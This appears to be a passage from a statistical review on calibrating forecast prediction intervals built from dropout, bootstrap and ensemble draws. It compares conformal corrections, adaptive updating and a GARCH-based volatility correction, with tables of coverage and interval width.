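In the earlier example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, while the model's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 at nine inputs out of ten and 2 at the rare tenth. If the draws match the model's error but leave out the noise, their raw 90% intervals cover 57% of outcomes. The table compares three corrections that each give 90% coverage on average, assuming normal errors and a very large calibration set.

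| 90% interval | Coverage, common inputs | Coverage, rare inputs | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant margin around the forecast | 93% | 63% | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Draws' percentiles plus a margin | 89% | 94% | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Draws' percentiles stretched by a factor | 89% | 99.9% | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Correct variances | 90% | 90% | 4.0 | 5.1 |

The added margin works well because the missing noise is the same at every input. Stretching does worse than ignoring the draws because it widens the intervals at rare inputs far more than necessary. Stretching would be right if the draws were too narrow by the same factor everywhere. If the forecaster first adds sampled noise to the draws, much less correction is needed with either method.

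### Conformalised dropout

*Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* corrects dropout intervals by using held-out data to choose their percentiles. It counts how many held-out outcomes fall between the $t/2$ and $1-t/2$ percentiles of the dropout draws for each of several values of $t$, then keeps the $t$ that gives the target coverage.

The test used five public datasets and a target coverage of 80%. Each of 20 runs drew 1,000 observations and used 562 for training, 188 for calibration and 250 for testing. The table gives coverage, with average width in parentheses.

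| Dataset | Raw dropout | Corrected dropout | Constant conformal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 67% (0.61) | 81% (0.84) | 87% (1.05) |
| Graphics-processor run times | 53% (0.52) | 77% (0.93) | 85% (0.65) |
| Superconductors | 45% (0.45) | 80% (1.09) | 79% (1.12) |
| Blog comments | 50% (0.30) | 80% (0.64) | 83% (0.32) |
| News popularity | 68% (0.45) | 81% (0.62) | 83% (0.91) |

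The correction worked as intended for coverage. Results varied between runs by 3 to 5 points, about as much as expected from random variation in the calibration and test sets.

Dropout did less well on interval width. On the run times and blog comments, the constant margin covered more outcomes with intervals 30% and 50% narrower, so using the dropout spread to predict where errors are large was worse than ignoring it. For normal draws, changing the percentile level multiplies all the widths by the same factor, so adjusting the level has the same weakness as stretching. A network trained to predict the percentiles directly, with its own conformal correction, gave narrower intervals than corrected dropout on all five datasets. It covered 80% or 81% of outcomes on four of them and 74% on news popularity.

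The constant margin's 87% coverage on the concrete data is oddly high. With 188 calibration points and no ties, the theorem gives an average of 80.4%, and the average over 20 runs should be within about two points of that. The margin was probably wider than the method requires, which would exaggerate dropout's advantage on that dataset.

Choosing different percentiles also can't widen the interval beyond the most extreme draws, whereas an added margin can be as large as needed. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the draws have one of 0.3, the full range of 1,000 draws covers only about 65% of outcomes, so no choice of $t$ reaches 80%.

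### The same correction for dropout and bootstrap draws

*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* applies one procedure to any source of draws: train the model, choose a score, find the threshold $q$ on held-out data, and search numerically for the values at which a new outcome's score would equal $q$. Because the search is numerical, a forecaster can use scores that give no formula for the interval's limits.

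The experiments compared 100 dropout passes with 15 networks trained on block-bootstrap samples, using one-step-ahead forecasts on six collections of real series. After each test outcome, the procedure added the new score to the calibration set and dropped the oldest. The table gives results for a recurrent network with a 90% target, with coverage in parentheses. The score in the table is the interval score divided by the range of the test data, with an extra penalty for low coverage, so lower is better.

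| Series | Dropout, constant margin | Dropout, percentile score | Bootstrap, constant margin | Bootstrap, percentile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, weekly | 0.50 (90%) | 0.47 (86%) | 0.50 (90%) | 0.46 (91%) |
| Mixed, daily | 0.51 (85%) | 0.34 (89%) | 0.34 (88%) | 0.28 (90%) |
| US economy, monthly | 0.80 (87%) | 0.74 (90%) | 0.75 (86%) | 0.61 (89%) |
| Solar power | 0.58 (90%) | 0.59 (90%) | 0.62 (90%) | 0.58 (90%) |
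| Wind power | 0.84 (86%) | 0.69 (87%) | 0.95 (83%) | 0.78 (84%) |

Using the draws improved the score in nine of the ten comparisons. The bootstrap scored slightly better than dropout on four of the five collections, but scores varied so much between series that this is weak evidence for ranking one above the other. Fifteen refits were enough. The 5th percentile of 15 draws is a crude estimate, but it is equally crude for the calibration data, so the correction allows for it.

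On solar power, a network trained to predict percentiles directly scored 0.39, much better than both. Solar output can't go below zero and is often at or near it, so its noise is lopsided. Dropout and bootstrap draws of a fitted mean don't reproduce this lopsidedness, and a symmetric correction can't add it.

The sixth collection, daily pedestrian counts, included the COVID-19 period in its test data. Intervals based on the percentile score covered only 80% to 86% of outcomes across the dropout and bootstrap models, even with the calibration set updated every day.

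Two choices probably made the results look better than a forecaster should expect. The researchers discarded series on which at least two models forecast the test data badly. They also used the initial calibration set to decide when to stop training, so its errors were not entirely held out.

### Bootstrap ensembles without a separate calibration set

Calibration takes observations away from training. The bootstrap can avoid this because each resample omits about 37% of the observations, which can be used for calibration instead. *Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020) uses the omitted observations in a method called EnbPI.

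1. Train a network on each of $B$ bootstrap samples.
2. For each of the $T$ training observations, average the forecasts of the networks that did not train on it, and subtract the average from the outcome.
3. Forecast the next value with an average of the networks.
4. Add two percentiles of the $T$ errors to this forecast. For a 90% interval, these could be the 5th and 95th or the 2nd and 92nd. EnbPI takes whichever pair is closest together.
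5. As outcomes arrive, add their errors to the list and drop the oldest, without retraining.

With 30 networks, about 11 are available to forecast each training observation. EnbPI uses the bootstrap to get a good average forecast and a full set of held-out errors. It does not use the spread between the networks in the interval, so it avoids counting model error twice. But at any one time it gives every input the same width.

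The guarantee is weaker than that of split conformal prediction. Xu and Xie don't assume exchangeable data, but they do assume that the noise terms are independent or only briefly dependent, and that the fitted function approaches the true one as the series grows. Even with independent noise, their bound on the distance between the empirical distribution of the past $T$ noise terms and the true distribution is $\sqrt{\log(16T)/T}$, which is almost 10 percentage points for 1,000 observations. Coverage may be much closer to nominal in practice.

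Forecast errors in a time series often remain dependent on one another. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022) identifies this as a limitation of EnbPI and instead predicts the percentiles of the next error from recent ones. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) points out that EnbPI trains its networks only once, so they eventually stop describing a series whose behaviour changes. Updating the errors can't correct the outdated forecasts that result.

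### A small test of simple widening

A forecaster could also simply double the interval's width. *TEMPER* (Vercellino, 2026) compared this with conformal rules, but its forecast distribution comes from none of the three methods. TEMPER trains 80 soft decision trees together on the same data. Each tree has a mask that selects its inputs at random during training but is fixed when forecasting. A mixture of normal distributions then smooths the 80 forecasts. This design most resembles an ensemble trained without resampling, so the results are weak evidence about dropout, variational weights or the bootstrap.

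Vercellino forecast three simulated series from eight dates, at four horizons from 1 to 60 days. The first six dates supplied the calibration errors, and the last two were used for testing. The target coverage was 90%. Widths and scores are percentages of the series' level.

| Rule | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 54.2% | 6.3 | 29.5 |
| Width times 1.5 | 79.2% | 9.4 | 19.5 |
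| Width times 2 | 91.7% | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| Conformal, absolute error | 83.3% | 21.9 | 22.2 |
| Conformal, error divided by raw half-width | 95.8% | 17.7 | 18.4 |

Doubling had the best score, but the test has only 24 outcomes, so 91.7% means 22 of them and 83.3% means 20. The comparison is even weaker because forecasts from the same date share many of the same shocks. The factor of 2 was also the better of two factors tried on the same outcomes, and another series might need 1.3 or 4.

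The conformal rules were calibrated on very few errors. If Vercellino pooled the three series, there were 18 for each horizon, and the 90% rule uses the largest of them. One bad forecast therefore sets the width, which helps explain why the absolute-error intervals were so wide. The rule that used TEMPER's own spread had narrower intervals and higher coverage, which fits the argument for taking the shape from the forecast distribution.

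### Limits of the guarantee

The conformal guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as outcomes. A forecaster has only one calibration set, and the threshold computed from it may be too low or too high for all later predictions. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives how much coverage varies as a result. With $n$ calibration observations and true average coverage $c$, the long-run coverage of one calibrated forecaster has standard deviation $\sqrt{c(1-c)/(n+2)}$, whatever the model. For a 90% target, this is 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration observations, 2.1 with 199 and 0.9 with 999.

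The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs, so the constant margin in the earlier table satisfies it while missing more than a third of outcomes at the rare inputs. As a remedy, Randahl and colleagues describe calibrating separately within groups, such as regions or types of customer. Each group then has its own guarantee but needs enough observations. Splitting 199 observations into ten equal groups leaves about 20 in each, and coverage within a group can easily be six percentage points off. No conformal method can guarantee the right coverage at every individual input without further assumptions.

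Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet in forecasting. If errors grow after the calibration period, past errors give intervals that are too narrow, however many there are. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives the scores unequal weights, so recent ones can count for more. If the weight falls by 1% with each day of age, a long history carries about as much information as 199 equally weighted scores. A faster decline follows the drift more closely but makes the threshold noisier.

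### Adaptive updating

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let hits and misses adjust the interval. They replace the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ in the conformal rule with a working value $\alpha_t$ and update it after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With a 90% target and their step size of $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level settles only when misses occur 10% of the time.

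The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the rule issues an infinitely wide interval, which can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. Above 1, the interval is empty, and the certain miss brings $\alpha_t$ down. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Write $m_T$ for the share of the first $T$ intervals that miss. Adding up the updates gives

$$|m_T-\alpha|\le\frac1T\left(1+\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right).$$

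With $\alpha_1=0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma=0.005$, the miss rate is certain to be within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 outcomes and within 1.8 points after 10,000. A step size ten times larger reduces the 1,000-outcome bound to 1.9 points but makes the widths vary more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a later paper on the same approach, adapts to changes in the size of the drift.

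Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. They plotted results for four stocks where a fixed $\alpha$ had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. For all 12, the adaptive intervals kept coverage over two-year windows close to 90%.

Adaptive updating can also reduce differences in coverage between groups. In *CONTINA*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) forecast hourly taxi and bicycle use in New York and Chicago, where raw dropout and bootstrap intervals had covered far less than the 90% target. They set the corrections on December data and applied them from January to April. For New York taxis in April, a constant conformal margin covered 89.8% of outcomes overall, but only 71.9% in the worst region. Adaptive updating raised coverage in the worst region to 88.9%. Their own version, which adjusts the step size separately for each region,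 raised it to 89.4%.

The method depends on quick feedback. Someone who forecasts demand twelve months ahead must wait a year to learn whether an interval missed, and the widths stay wrong in the meantime.

### Coverage in every period

Long-run coverage is a weak requirement. A forecaster could achieve exactly 90% coverage by repeatedly issuing nine infinitely wide intervals and then an empty one. In real failures, which are less extreme, too much coverage in calm periods makes up for too little in volatile ones.

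In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) examined forecasts of bicycle rentals by three large networks trained on many different series. The 80% intervals had about the right coverage overall, but coverage fell below 60% over some stretches of 100 forecasts, mostly in summer, when demand and errors were larger.

Their correction forecasts the size of the next error. It divides each past error by the spread that the forecaster had reported, giving a standardised error $e_t$, and fits a GARCH model, a standard tool for financial volatility:

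$$s_t^2=\omega+a\,e_{t-1}^2+b\,s_{t-1}^2 .$$

The next interval is the product of the reported spread, $s_t$ and percentiles of the remaining errors. Suppose $\omega=0.1$, $a=0.2$, $b=0.7$ and the current $s_t$ is 1. A standardised error of 3 then raises $s_t$ to 1.61, which makes the interval 61% wider. Adaptive updating responds only to whether a miss occurred. At an 80% target with $\gamma=0.005$, one miss widens a normal interval by less than 1%.

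Cho and Matteson measured coverage over every run of 100 consecutive forecasts. The table shows how many percentage points coverage typically was from 80% when one of the three networks forecast one to four steps ahead.

| Series | Uncorrected | Adaptive updating | EnbPI | Volatility correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 7.9 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| Colorado River flow | 8.9 | 19.2 | 21.0 | 6.2 |
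| Electricity demand | 8.0 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 5.7 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 8.0 | 15.7 | 17.3 | 6.4 |

Even perfect intervals with independent misses would have a distance of 4 points, so the volatility correction is close to the best possible result. Adaptive updating had almost exactly the right average coverage on all four series, between 79.5% and 80.4%, but its local coverage was less steady than that of the uncorrected intervals, possibly because it replaced the networks' own varying widths with margins based on past errors.

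The volatility correction loses the distribution-free guarantee because it relies on the GARCH model being roughly right. The model's volatility forecasts also return to the long-run average after a few steps, so the correction's advantage shrinks at longer horizons, especially for 95% intervals. Cho and Matteson didn't test it on dropout, variational or bootstrap draws, but the same calculation works with the standard deviation of the draws as the reported spread.
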